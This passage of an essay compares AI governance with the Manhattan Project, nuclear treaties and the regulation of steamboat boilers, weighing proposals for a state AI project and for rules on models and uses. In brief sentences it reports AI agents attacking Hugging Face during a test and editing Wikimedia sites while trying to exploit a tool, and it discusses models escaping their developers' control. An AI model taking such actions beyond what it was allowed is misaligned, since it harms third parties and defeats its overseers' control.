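Zaidi and Dafoe think radical plans were considered in 1946 because the bomb and the war had frightened people into setting aside their usual assumptions. Garton Ash cites a Chatham House paper arguing that global coordination on AI will also need a major crisis. He thinks even this is too optimistic, because companies are competing for profit, the United States and China are competing for power, and an AI disaster would not hurt all of them equally. He adds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force a quarter of a century after Hiroshima.

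The events of 1945 and 1946 support his doubt. Hiroshima put international control on the agenda within months, but it also led Stalin to speed up his programme. A week after Baruch's speech, The Spectator (1946) already referred to the "first shock of horror" of ten months earlier and called for an effort to keep the issue before the public.

Later shocks did lead to agreements when both sides were frightened and the terms were less demanding. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962, and by the following August they had set up a hotline and signed a ban on most nuclear tests. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread fallout across Europe. Five months later the IAEA's members adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on providing help after them. They could move quickly partly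 because the agency had already published guidelines on both subjects.

An AI disaster is more likely to lead to conventions like these than to an international authority that owns the data centres. Governments could draft them now, starting with a duty to warn other countries when a model gets out of its developer's control.

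## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

While diplomats discuss an AI counterpart to the IAEA, several American officials and writers want the United States to build the most powerful AI first, and they usually call this a Manhattan Project. Some use the name for a plan to gather the leading researchers at guarded sites under government direction, while others use it for ordinary research funding.

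### From a secret site to a research programme

Leopold Aschenbrenner's version is the closest to the original Manhattan Project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the government will be "at the helm" of American AI development by 2027 or 2028. A core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure location, the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress will spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He expects the companies to work under contract, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon. He concedes that this would leave far more in private hands than nuclear weapons policy does, since private firms make parts for American warheads but may never hold a finished one.

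Other papers deal with the practical side. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) is based on a year of research into how to set up and secure a national project. It claims that all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access to their work. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, would give the Army much the same job it had in the war, building and guarding the places where scientists work.

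The best-known proposal comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. All twelve members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). In particular, the commission asked Congress for money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX rating", the highest priority in the defence procurement system, which makes suppliers fill the government's orders before anyone else's. The recommendation does not mention secrecy. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, report that the commission gave no specific investment strategy.

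In Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, said the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, because the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had both been "contracts with industry". Both did rely on contracts, but in the Manhattan Project the Army owned the plants that DuPont and Union Carbide ran, and the government kept the bombs and the patents. A contract that left the finished AI system with the company would be a very different arrangement.

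Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the name more loosely. On 28 February 2025 he visited Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had enriched its uranium, and declared the country "at the start of Manhattan Project 2", according to WPLN's local radio report *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. His main announcement was that his department would promote nuclear energy there, largely to power AI. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) describes the occasion as a one-day event in which more than 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories tried out AI models. OpenAI co-hosted it, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, issued a statement alongside Wright's.

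### What the Genesis Mission does

President Trump went further on 24 November 2025 with an executive order calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Department of Energy would connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in a single platform, use it to train models for particular sciences, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and help run experiments. The Department of Energy (2025) said the aim was to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

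This is a programme for using AI in research. The order includes no plan to build AGI before China, and it provides for work with universities, companies and even, where appropriate, other countries. Some of the data is classified, so there are security rules, but the programme as a whole is public. The order provides no funding, and much of the work is "subject to available appropriations".

The department started quickly. In December 2025 it announced more than $320 million for early work and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia. In February 2026 it published a list of 26 scientific challenges, six more than the order required. These steps show that officials were organising the programme, but they provide little evidence about whether it produces better science.

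A more demanding deadline fell on 21 August 2026, 270 days after the order. By then the energy secretary was to "seek to demonstrate" that the platform could work on at least one of the challenges. He also had to report to the president by 24 November 2026 on measurable scientific advances, partnerships and the state of the platform. The order does not require him to publish the report, so outsiders have to judge Genesis largely by what the department chooses to announce.

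### Three Manhattan Projects a year

The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion through the end of 1945. La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* rounds this up to $2 billion and converts it to about $36 billion today, which implies that prices have risen 18-fold. The newspaper compares this with the $660 billion to $725 billion that the largest American cloud and AI companies planned to invest in 2026, and concludes that the industry spends as much as the Manhattan Project cost every 19 days.

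Adjusting only for prices exaggerates the difference, because the American economy was much smaller in the 1940s. Its output in dollars has grown about 140-fold since 1944. By Ord's estimate, the project cost 0.75% of one year's GDP, and the peak year took 0.38%. American GDP is now roughly $32 trillion, so the equivalent burden today would be

0.0075 × $32 trillion = $240 billion for the whole project

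0.0038 × $32 trillion ≈ $122 billion in the peak year

| | Manhattan Project | Planned company investment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the time | $1.9 billion in total | $725 billion in one year |
| Adjusted for prices | About $34 billion | $725 billion |
| Adjusted for the size of the economy | About $240 billion | $725 billion |
| Highest share of GDP in a year | 0.38% | 2.3% |

On this fairer measure, the companies planned to spend the equivalent of three Manhattan Projects in 2026. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's similar figure of 0.4% of GDP for the peak year and puts it at about $100 billion today.

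The comparison is still rough, because the $725 billion includes what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend abroad and on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. It also leaves out researchers' pay. But even if only half went to AI in the United States, that half would be about three times the wartime project's peak as a share of GDP. The four companies planned to spend about $320 million, the amount for Genesis, every four hours.

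In 2019 the historian Martin and the philosopher of science Halina argued in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that only a wealthy state, and probably only in wartime, would spend as much on one technical project as the Manhattan Project cost. They found no government spending close to that on AI. Companies have since spent more without a war, which overturns this older objection to the analogy. A state project would therefore add little money, and its supporters have to show that government control would be worth having for other reasons.

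The economic historian Adam Tooze argued in a *Financial Times* column in autumn 2026 that the source of the money also matters. He calls the Manhattan Project a model of industrial policy run by government experts, and finds it odd that an administration hostile to state-funded university science should claim it. The main figures in AI are businesspeople with huge conflicts of interest. They first funded AI with their companies' cash, but the race now depends on Wall Street. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of protecting a fragile monopoly.

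Tooze is right that private finance makes a difference. DuPont worked for a fee of one dollar and had no investors waiting for a return on the bomb, whereas a company that has borrowed to build data centres needs something to sell. But public money did not make the wartime project easier to stop. The project continued after its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb, and Byrnes worried about what Congress would say if two billion dollars produced nothing. Tooze dates fears of global catastrophe to the hydrogen bomb of the 1950s, which is correct for nuclear war, but in 1942 Teller had already raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

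### Who owns it, who works on it and who decides

Poneman (2024), a former deputy energy secretary, points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that no government can now hope to monopolise AI. He writes that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector. Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI vary in how much of this they would change.

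| | Manhattan Project | Aschenbrenner's project | Genesis Mission | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the facilities | The Army | Probably companies, working under contract | The Energy Department and its partners | Companies |
| Who employs the scientists | Mostly universities and contractors | The merged laboratories | National laboratories, universities and companies | Companies |
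| Who decides on use or release | The president | A government chain of command | The energy secretary, for access to the platform | Company executives |
| What it produces | A bomb | Superintelligence | Tools for research | New models every few months |

La Nación describes Los Alamos as a place of uniforms and a military chain of command. The Army did run the site, but most of the scientists there were civilians employed by the University of California. The government could therefore control what the scientists made without employing them directly, as long as it owned the plants and the product and was the only customer.

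The Genesis order leaves ownership unsettled. It told the energy secretary to write policies on who owns and may sell the programme's inventions, including those from experiments that AI directs. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* objects that the government is sharing the costs among taxpayers and may leave the benefits to companies. It contrasts this with the atomic bomb, which the government owned and which was built to win a war that Congress had declared. The point about ownership is fair. But the commentary also criticises Genesis for bypassing Congress, and the wartime project was much worse in that respect, since nearly every member voted for its funds without knowing what they were for.

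A commentary in Mint goes further and calls the Manhattan Project and AI development "polar opposites". It argues that the American government started the atomic project, oversaw all of it and understood the science involved, whereas AI has developed outside government. The claim about oversight is the strongest of these. Refugee scientists had to persuade the government to start the project, and British physicists had to persuade it to move faster. The government's understanding was also limited. Truman had his first full briefing less than four months before Hiroshima, and physicists' guesses at the yield of the Trinity test differed by a factor of 150.

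Washington's advantage in the Manhattan Project was that everyone who understood the bomb worked for the government, directly or under contract, and had to answer its questions. Outside groups such as METR do test AI models, so La Nación goes too far in arguing that any agency supervising AI would depend on what the companies tell it because nobody outside them can evaluate their models. But these groups need the companies' permission to test models before release. A government could remove that obstacle with a law requiring companies to grant access, which would cost far less than taking over the laboratories.

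### Security, authority and coordination

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is reason enough for a state project. If China makes stealing model weights its top priority, no private company is likely to stop it, so the intelligence agencies would have to vet and monitor researchers and the government would have to protect the data centres. On security, this argument is plausible, because a government can do background checks and counter-espionage that a company can't.

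The wartime record is less encouraging than he suggests. The Army kept its uranium and plutonium, but Fuchs and Hall got the design of the implosion bomb past security and censorship. The metal was easier to guard because there were only a few kilograms of it and a thief had to carry it out. Model weights are valuable in the way plutonium was, but they can leave a building as easily as a design. An AI project would have to protect them with methods that failed to protect secrets in 1945, though it could also use technical measures Groves lacked, such as hardware that limits how fast data can leave a site.

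He argues that the people who run AI companies lack democratic authority because nobody elected them, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. In War on the Rocks, Gibbons similarly compares the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic with an American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone. But a president is subject to election, impeachment and removal under the 25th Amendment, and officers may refuse an illegal order, while AI executives answer to investors. She concludes that rules for every company are the only way to reduce the danger.

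In 1945 most of those checks could not have restrained the Manhattan Project. Congress did not know about the project, so it could hardly have impeached anyone over it, and when scientists tried to reach the president, Groves held their petition until it was too late. Aschenbrenner says the secrecy towards Congress should not be repeated, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's senior officials. That would help, but senators would still have to judge a secret programme mainly by what its own managers told them.

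State control is also not necessarily more cautious than private control. Gibbons recounts that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing uses connected with autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that the Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a move courts have called unlawful. If Anthropic had been part of a merged national laboratory, it could not have refused those uses.

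The argument from coordination is probably the best of the three. Competing companies find it hard to slow down, even when all of them would like to. A single project with a clear lead over China could "spend some of our lead", in Aschenbrenner's phrase, by delaying a training run until it had solved a safety problem. No American competitor would overtake it in the meantime.

The Manhattan Project had this kind of lead. By the end of 1944 its leaders knew that Germany was out of the race, and the Soviet Union was more than four years from its first test. But they sped up the work in 1945, because the war with Japan and the money already spent had given them new reasons to finish. A national AI project would therefore need a rule, set in advance, about when it must slow down, because merging the laboratories would make slowing down possible but would not ensure it.

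### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating if its supporters' assumptions were true. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A country about to lose would then have a strong reason to attack before its rival finished. Both countries would cut corners on safety and might lose control of what they built. And if the American government won, whoever controlled the system would hold so much power that elections and courts might no longer restrain them.

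Katzke and Futerman also dispute the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. La Nación describes the race this way and traces the idea to mathematicians at RAND in 1950. Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint and races only because it doesn't trust the other.

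Some invented numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, a race between both countries at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If racing alone is worth 5, the government always does better by racing, and this is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth only 3, because the system might escape control or provoke an attack, the choice depends on *p*, the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is better when

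4*p* > 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or *p* > ½

The two sides disagree mainly about how dangerous it would be to win the race to superintelligence. A leader who thinks superintelligence will be easy to control will see a prisoner's dilemma, and no argument about trust will change that. When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control, he first said that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese. He also acknowledged that there were risks, but his preference for an American win does not address whether winning is safe.

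The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* would not have been a good one in 1942. Nobody could trust Hitler to refrain from building a bomb, and once the physicists had ruled out igniting the atmosphere, there was no risk of a fission bomb escaping its makers' control. The paper's lesson is more relevant to the project's last year, when Germany was no longer a threat and the next rival, the Soviet Union, was still an ally.

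Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* claims that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the Manhattan Project gathered momentum. The dates support this, but the Americans didn't know it and made little effort to find out. Kuiken's advice could lead to the same mistake. He told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Preparing for surprises is sensible, but a government that commits to a race without asking for evidence will also have trouble noticing when the race is over.

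### A project with no Trinity test

Martin and Halina's most durable objection is that the Manhattan Project had a defined product. Its leaders needed to bring together enough fissile material quickly enough, and everyone involved knew after the Trinity test that they had succeeded, whereas there is no agreed equivalent of that test for AGI.

Without an agreed finish, the managers of a project to build AGI would have no natural point at which to stop, and the commission's definition leaves the finish unclear. It describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A model could meet the first standard and fail the second. When Brockman presented OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he welcomed his audience to the era of AGI. If he was right, the commission's race finished less than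 two years after it was proposed, without a government programme. Otherwise, Congress would need to know what was still missing before funding the rest.

Martin and Halina are less convincing when they say the hard science was complete before the Manhattan Project began. The basic theory was sound, but the Los Alamos physicists learned only in 1944 that reactor plutonium would not work in a gun-type bomb, and xenon shut down the first Hanford reactor that September. The people running a crash programme can cope with surprises like these if they can recognise them as obstacles to a known goal.

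*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, raises a related difficulty. If AI is an input to thousands of products, like electricity, a government doesn't have to control the whole industry to keep AI's military uses secret. It would need to find a hard step that China could not reproduce. In the 1940s that step was making fissile material, which took five-sixths of the Manhattan Project's money. The nearest equivalent for AI is making advanced chips, and the government can restrict chip exports without running a laboratory.

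Gibbons also objects that "surety", the American nuclear planners' term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control, is much harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear weapons. She is probably right. AI companies earn money by distributing their models as widely as possible, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that OpenAI could not reliably contain its agents even in a test.

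Nuclear surety came long after the Manhattan Project, whose secrecy nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge. As late as January 1961, a bomber broke apart over North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs went through most of the steps towards exploding before a single switch stopped it. A state AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project would inherit its haste and would have to develop the safety practices of later decades for itself.

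Gibbons also criticises the Manhattan framing, and recalls that Einstein regretted signing the 1939 letter to Roosevelt. Einstein may have blamed himself too much, since the crash programme began only after the British MAUD report of 1941. She argues more broadly that the government needs time to deal with the dangers of AI, and that a race is a poor way to get it.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

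By late 2026, Washington had set up something much more modest than any of these proposals. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord that Trump called morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams for the purpose, work with independent outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. After another meeting with officials in December, the White House said the companies would have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. It wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

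This arrangement is almost the reverse of the Manhattan Project. The companies keep their laboratories, their models and the decision to release them, and they face no legal penalty for breaking the accord. The accord could still be useful if the auditors see enough and publish what they find. The committee will judge whether the companies have kept their promises, so it matters a great deal who chooses its members and who can dismiss them.

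On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Engadget's *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the Force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others.

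The Super Intelligence Force has a smaller assignment than its name suggests. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government should do about them. It must also look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under existing law, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Five days before announcing the Force, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. The order doesn't define a new technology, so it may cause confusion if Congress debates a ban on superintelligence while agencies use the same term for ordinary software such as spam filters.

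The Force is closer to Briggs's uranium committee of 1939 than to Groves's organisation. Like the committee, it brought together officials from several parts of government to advise a president. But Briggs was deciding whether to pay for research that hardly anyone else was funding, while Clayton's group is catching up with companies that already sell products.

The Force also has two jobs that may conflict. Trump told it to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", but it must also examine the risks. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar combination of duties, and in 1956 it approved the Detroit reactor against its own experts' advice. Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". If he treats that as the main risk, his report will probably recommend less oversight than the incidents of 2026 seem to warrant.

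Even so, the Force has begun by asking for information. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 October that it had told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Justice Department then announced its own task force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that this task force will coordinate prosecutions and investigations involving AI, with an emphasis on misuse by foreign states and criminals, and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Prosecuting people who steal AI technology would provide a small part of the security Aschenbrenner argues for, without moving researchers to the desert.

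The Force's report is due in the first half of February 2027, with the exact date depending on when the 120 days began. If the companies' committee first meets on 31 January, Clayton will have two weeks at most to take account of anything the committee finds.

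## Steamboat boilers: regulating a general-purpose technology

Supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI assume that the country that builds the most powerful system first will gain the most. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), arguing that a general-purpose technology makes a country powerful when it spreads through the whole economy, regardless of who invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically. Ding attributes much of this to America's large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools across industries. By the same reasoning, the United States might gain more from helping hospitals and small manufacturers learn to use AI than from finishing a model a few months before China.

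Ding studies economic growth over decades, so his cases cannot show whether AI could give a country a sudden military advantage. But they support a common objection to the nuclear analogy, that AI is more like steam or electricity than a bomb.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them. New AI methods can arrive suddenly, but companies have to turn them into products, and customers have to reorganise their work around those products. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained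 little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Kishtainy also expects a delay, but a shorter one, because computers raised productivity faster than steam did. A regulator who counts on having forty years could easily run out of time.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments should mostly regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rely on spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff. They also want resilience, which means preparing to limit harm from any source, for example through incident reporting and better defences for infrastructure. Because they expect slow adoption in risky fields, they think regulators will usually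 have time to write rules for each sector.

They think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build bombs but had little reason to race to build unsafe power stations, because an accident would hurt their own people first. This argument is mostly right, although fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, and the American government approved the Detroit reactor in 1956 because it was in a hurry.

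Narayanan and Kapoor list nineteenth-century steamboats among the industries in which companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation stopped them. Steamboats are a good test of their advice because Congress began to regulate boilers while engineers still disagreed about what caused the explosions.

### Why boilers exploded

In 1824 a boiler on the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives discussed a ban on high-pressure engines. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, House members had almost no information about boilers and little of the session left, so the resolution did not pass. That was probably fortunate, because boats on the Mississippi and its tributaries depended on high-pressure engines, and a House committee later found that low-pressure boilers had injured more people.

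Some engineers thought water inside an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Others thought water pumped into a boiler full of hot, dry steam turned to vapour so quickly that it burst the metal. Many people blamed the explosions on racing captains and drunken engineers, some of whom had trained for only three months.

In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the House told the Treasury secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments. Historians usually call this the first federal grant for scientific research. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi 1994) describes the work of a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, whose experiments from 1831 to 1836 included blowing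 up boilers in a quarry.

The experiments ruled out both theories. Water did not break down in a boiler, and pumping it into hot, dry steam lowered the pressure. Bache's team also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, so inspectors had good reason to look for weak metal.

Most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped when the boat did, while the fires kept burning. The falling water level exposed metal, which overheated and weakened. Shortly before 1852, many owners installed a separate pump that worked while the boat stood still.

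The Institute's findings took much longer to reach the people who ran the boats. The Institute published its report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies. In 1849 the commissioner of patents included long extracts in his own report and printed 10,000 copies. The bad theories persisted even after that. *Boiler Explosions*, an online collection of old trade articles, includes an argument against "explosive electricity" from as late as 1872.

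### The laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed its first boiler law that year. Federal judges appointed inspectors to examine boilers twice a year, but the law gave them no standard to apply. The inspectors' only income was the $5 that owners paid per inspection, so they had a good reason to be lenient. Under the law, an explosion also counted as evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

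The second law, passed in August 1852, created a federal inspection service and required a real test of boilers. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy under pressure, and a weak boiler would leak or split during the test instead of exploding.

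The reason for the extra pressure is easy to see from the formula for stress in the wall of a cylinder:

stress = pressure × radius ÷ thickness

A typical steamboat boiler was 42 inches across, with iron a quarter of an inch thick. At a working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch, the stress in the iron was 110 × 21 ÷ 0.25, or 9,240 pounds per square inch. If the riveted seams gave way at 28,000, a plausible figure for wrought iron of the time, the boiler would burst in service once corrosion had thinned the metal to 0.08 inches. The test at 165 pounds would burst it at 0.12 inches, about half the original thickness, so inspectors could catch a dangerous boiler while it was still strong enough to hold its working pressure.

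The Act also required inspectors to license engineers and pilots, and it required owners to fit a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. Congress barred officials from issuing papers to passenger steamers that lacked the required fire precautions. Western boat owners supported the new inspections, provided the government paid for them.

The Treasury's new requirement for a patented safety guard went badly. The guard contained an alloy that was supposed to melt and release steam when a boiler overheated. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) treats the device as a failure and describes the engineers' revolt against it. A rule that requires a particular device depends on officials choosing a good one, unlike a pressure test, which sets a result that every boiler has to achieve.

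### Deaths before and after

"Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), by the historian John Burke, describes an unregulated system that kept failing until public anger and well-informed scientists overcame the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. Another historian estimated that boiler explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country from 1816 to 1848.

Langlois and colleagues tested Burke's account with estimates of how far people travelled on the western rivers. Their figures give these totals, which include crews:

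| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Person-miles (billions) | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 90 | 937 | 3.5 | 265 |
| 1839–1852 | 151 | 1,557 | 16.9 | 92 |
| 1853–1860 | 47 | 578 | 20.8 | 28 |

Deaths rose after 1838, but travel grew so much faster that the risk per mile fell by about two-thirds. A witness quoted by Scientific American remembered disasters as "constantly on the increase" before the 1852 law, which was true of the number of deaths but not of the danger to each passenger. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopaedia entry, reports more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the last eight months before the law. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply 238 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger number probably includes other kinds of accident.

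The table alone can't show how much each law helped, because the risk was already falling before 1838 as craftsmen made better boilers. Langlois and colleagues found no separate effect from the first law. The second law cut explosions per mile by about 65%, after allowing for the existing trend, crowding and the age of the boats. If the earlier pattern had continued, there would have been about 131 explosions from 1853 to 1860 instead of 47. At about 12 deaths each, the law saved roughly 1,000 lives in eight years.

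That estimate is probably too generous, since new pumps and glass water gauges were spreading at about the same time. The gap between the forecast and the actual rate also narrowed each year after 1856. At that pace, unregulated boats would have caught up around 1862. Even so, a thousand deaths is a lot to accept while waiting for owners to improve their boilers.

The three economists suggest that the government's research may have helped more than its rules, but their results offer little support for this. They found no statistically significant drop in explosions starting in 1850, the year after the commissioner of patents distributed the findings. The Franklin Institute's work seems to have helped most once Congress gave inspectors the power to act on it.

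### Does AI have a boiler?

A steamboat inspector did not need to know whether a boat carried cotton or passengers, because the boiler had one main way to fail and he could test for it separately from everything else on board. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, later compared steam engines with software in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, because engineers had built more powerful engines before they understood boilers.

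The trained model is the obvious counterpart to the boiler, since thousands of products can use the same model and a regulator can test it before anyone builds a product with it. But a model has no single quantity like pressure that an inspector can raise to one and a half times its normal level, and whether a skill is harmful often depends on what the user does with it. The phishing example is a good argument against expecting one test to certify a model as safe.

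The shutdown procedure, the test environment and the protection of model weights are closer to a boiler, because an inspector can check them without knowing what customers will do with the model. An overload test would give the model more computing time and better tools than it will have in ordinary use. Unlike a boiler test with cold water, this test could itself be dangerous. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test.

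The later history of boilers suggests a weakness in regulating only uses. Congress had regulated boilers on steamboats, but by the end of the nineteenth century most boilers were on land. In 1897 American boilers were still exploding at a rate of one a day. Massachusetts didn't adopt general boiler rules until 1907, although the inspection methods used on steamboats would have worked in factories. If a component can cause similar harm in many places, regulating one use at a time leaves people unprotected from the others until those are regulated too.

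A Lawfare commentary written after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI favours regulating development, deployment and use together. It cites aviation, where American regulators approve a new aircraft before it flies and also make rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers. The 1852 Act similarly required both boiler tests and licensed engineers. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that rules for models cannot replace rules for uses, but the steamboat case gives regulators no reason to adopt only one kind.

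### Learning from accidents

Congress could learn from steamboat explosions because there were so many of them. From 1825 to 1852, there were 241 on the western rivers, about nine a year, often at a dock in the middle of a town. In 1853, the first full year of the new law, there were five, compared with an average of 13 a year over the previous eight years. If the law had had no effect, the chance of five or fewer would have been about 1%.

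Regulators learn much more slowly when accidents are rare. Suppose a disaster happens on average once every 20 years, and a new rule cuts that risk in half. Ten years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the rule worked, because the chance of that was already 61% before the rule.

Investigators of AI accidents must also find out that one has happened. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, confirmed in October 2026 that OpenAI agents had edited its sites and tried to exploit a note-taking tool. According to Willison, the edits seem to have begun on 12 May, almost five months earlier. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that limits in the European reporting duty could leave such incidents unreported. Regulators will also need some equivalent of person-miles, such as the hours that agents run. Without it, they could mistake a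 growing industry for an increasingly dangerous one, as the *Scientific American* witness did, or overlook a real increase in danger.

Learning from accidents is acceptable when society can survive the largest one and compensate the victims. A steamboat explosion could kill only the people on board or nearby, but that could still mean many deaths. In April 1865, thirteen years after the Act, the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with about 2,100 people on board, although it was legally allowed to carry only 376. Most were Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. At least 1,100 people died, nearly twice as many as in all the western river explosions from 1853 to 1860.

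Regulators can reasonably monitor the results of a hospital AI that misses cases of sepsis and correct the rules, but they cannot wait for a first accident if a model might help someone cause a pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences against that danger outside the model, for example by controlling access to dangerous materials. This is good advice, but it works only if those defences are ready in time.

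They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk because further research might show that it is zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further observations settled the question. But the astronomers had seven years to look, and nobody could have made the asteroid arrive sooner, whereas AI companies can shorten the time governments have to find an answer.

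### Twenty-two years for boilers

An effective boiler law came 22 years after the *Helen McGregor* explosion. Many people died because of the delay, but the Franklin Institute's boiler research did not become obsolete in that time. Western steamboat engines had taken their mature form by the end of the 1830s, and later changes mainly made them more powerful. An inspector in 1852 was therefore testing much the same kind of boiler that the Institute had studied.

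AI has changed much faster than that since 2024. OpenAI took seven months to go from GPT-4o to o3, which scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A five-year study that began with GPT-4o would not finish until 2029. OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra by September 2026, when the study would have been less than half finished, so the study's results would describe a model that few people still used.

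Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that regulators should watch adoption, which has been much slower than invention. The economic evidence still favours them. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they note that American economic growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. But they also say that attackers do not have to wait for companies to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore gives governments time to deal with changes in employment, but may not give them time to prepare for cyberattacks.

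### Their reply to the events of 2026

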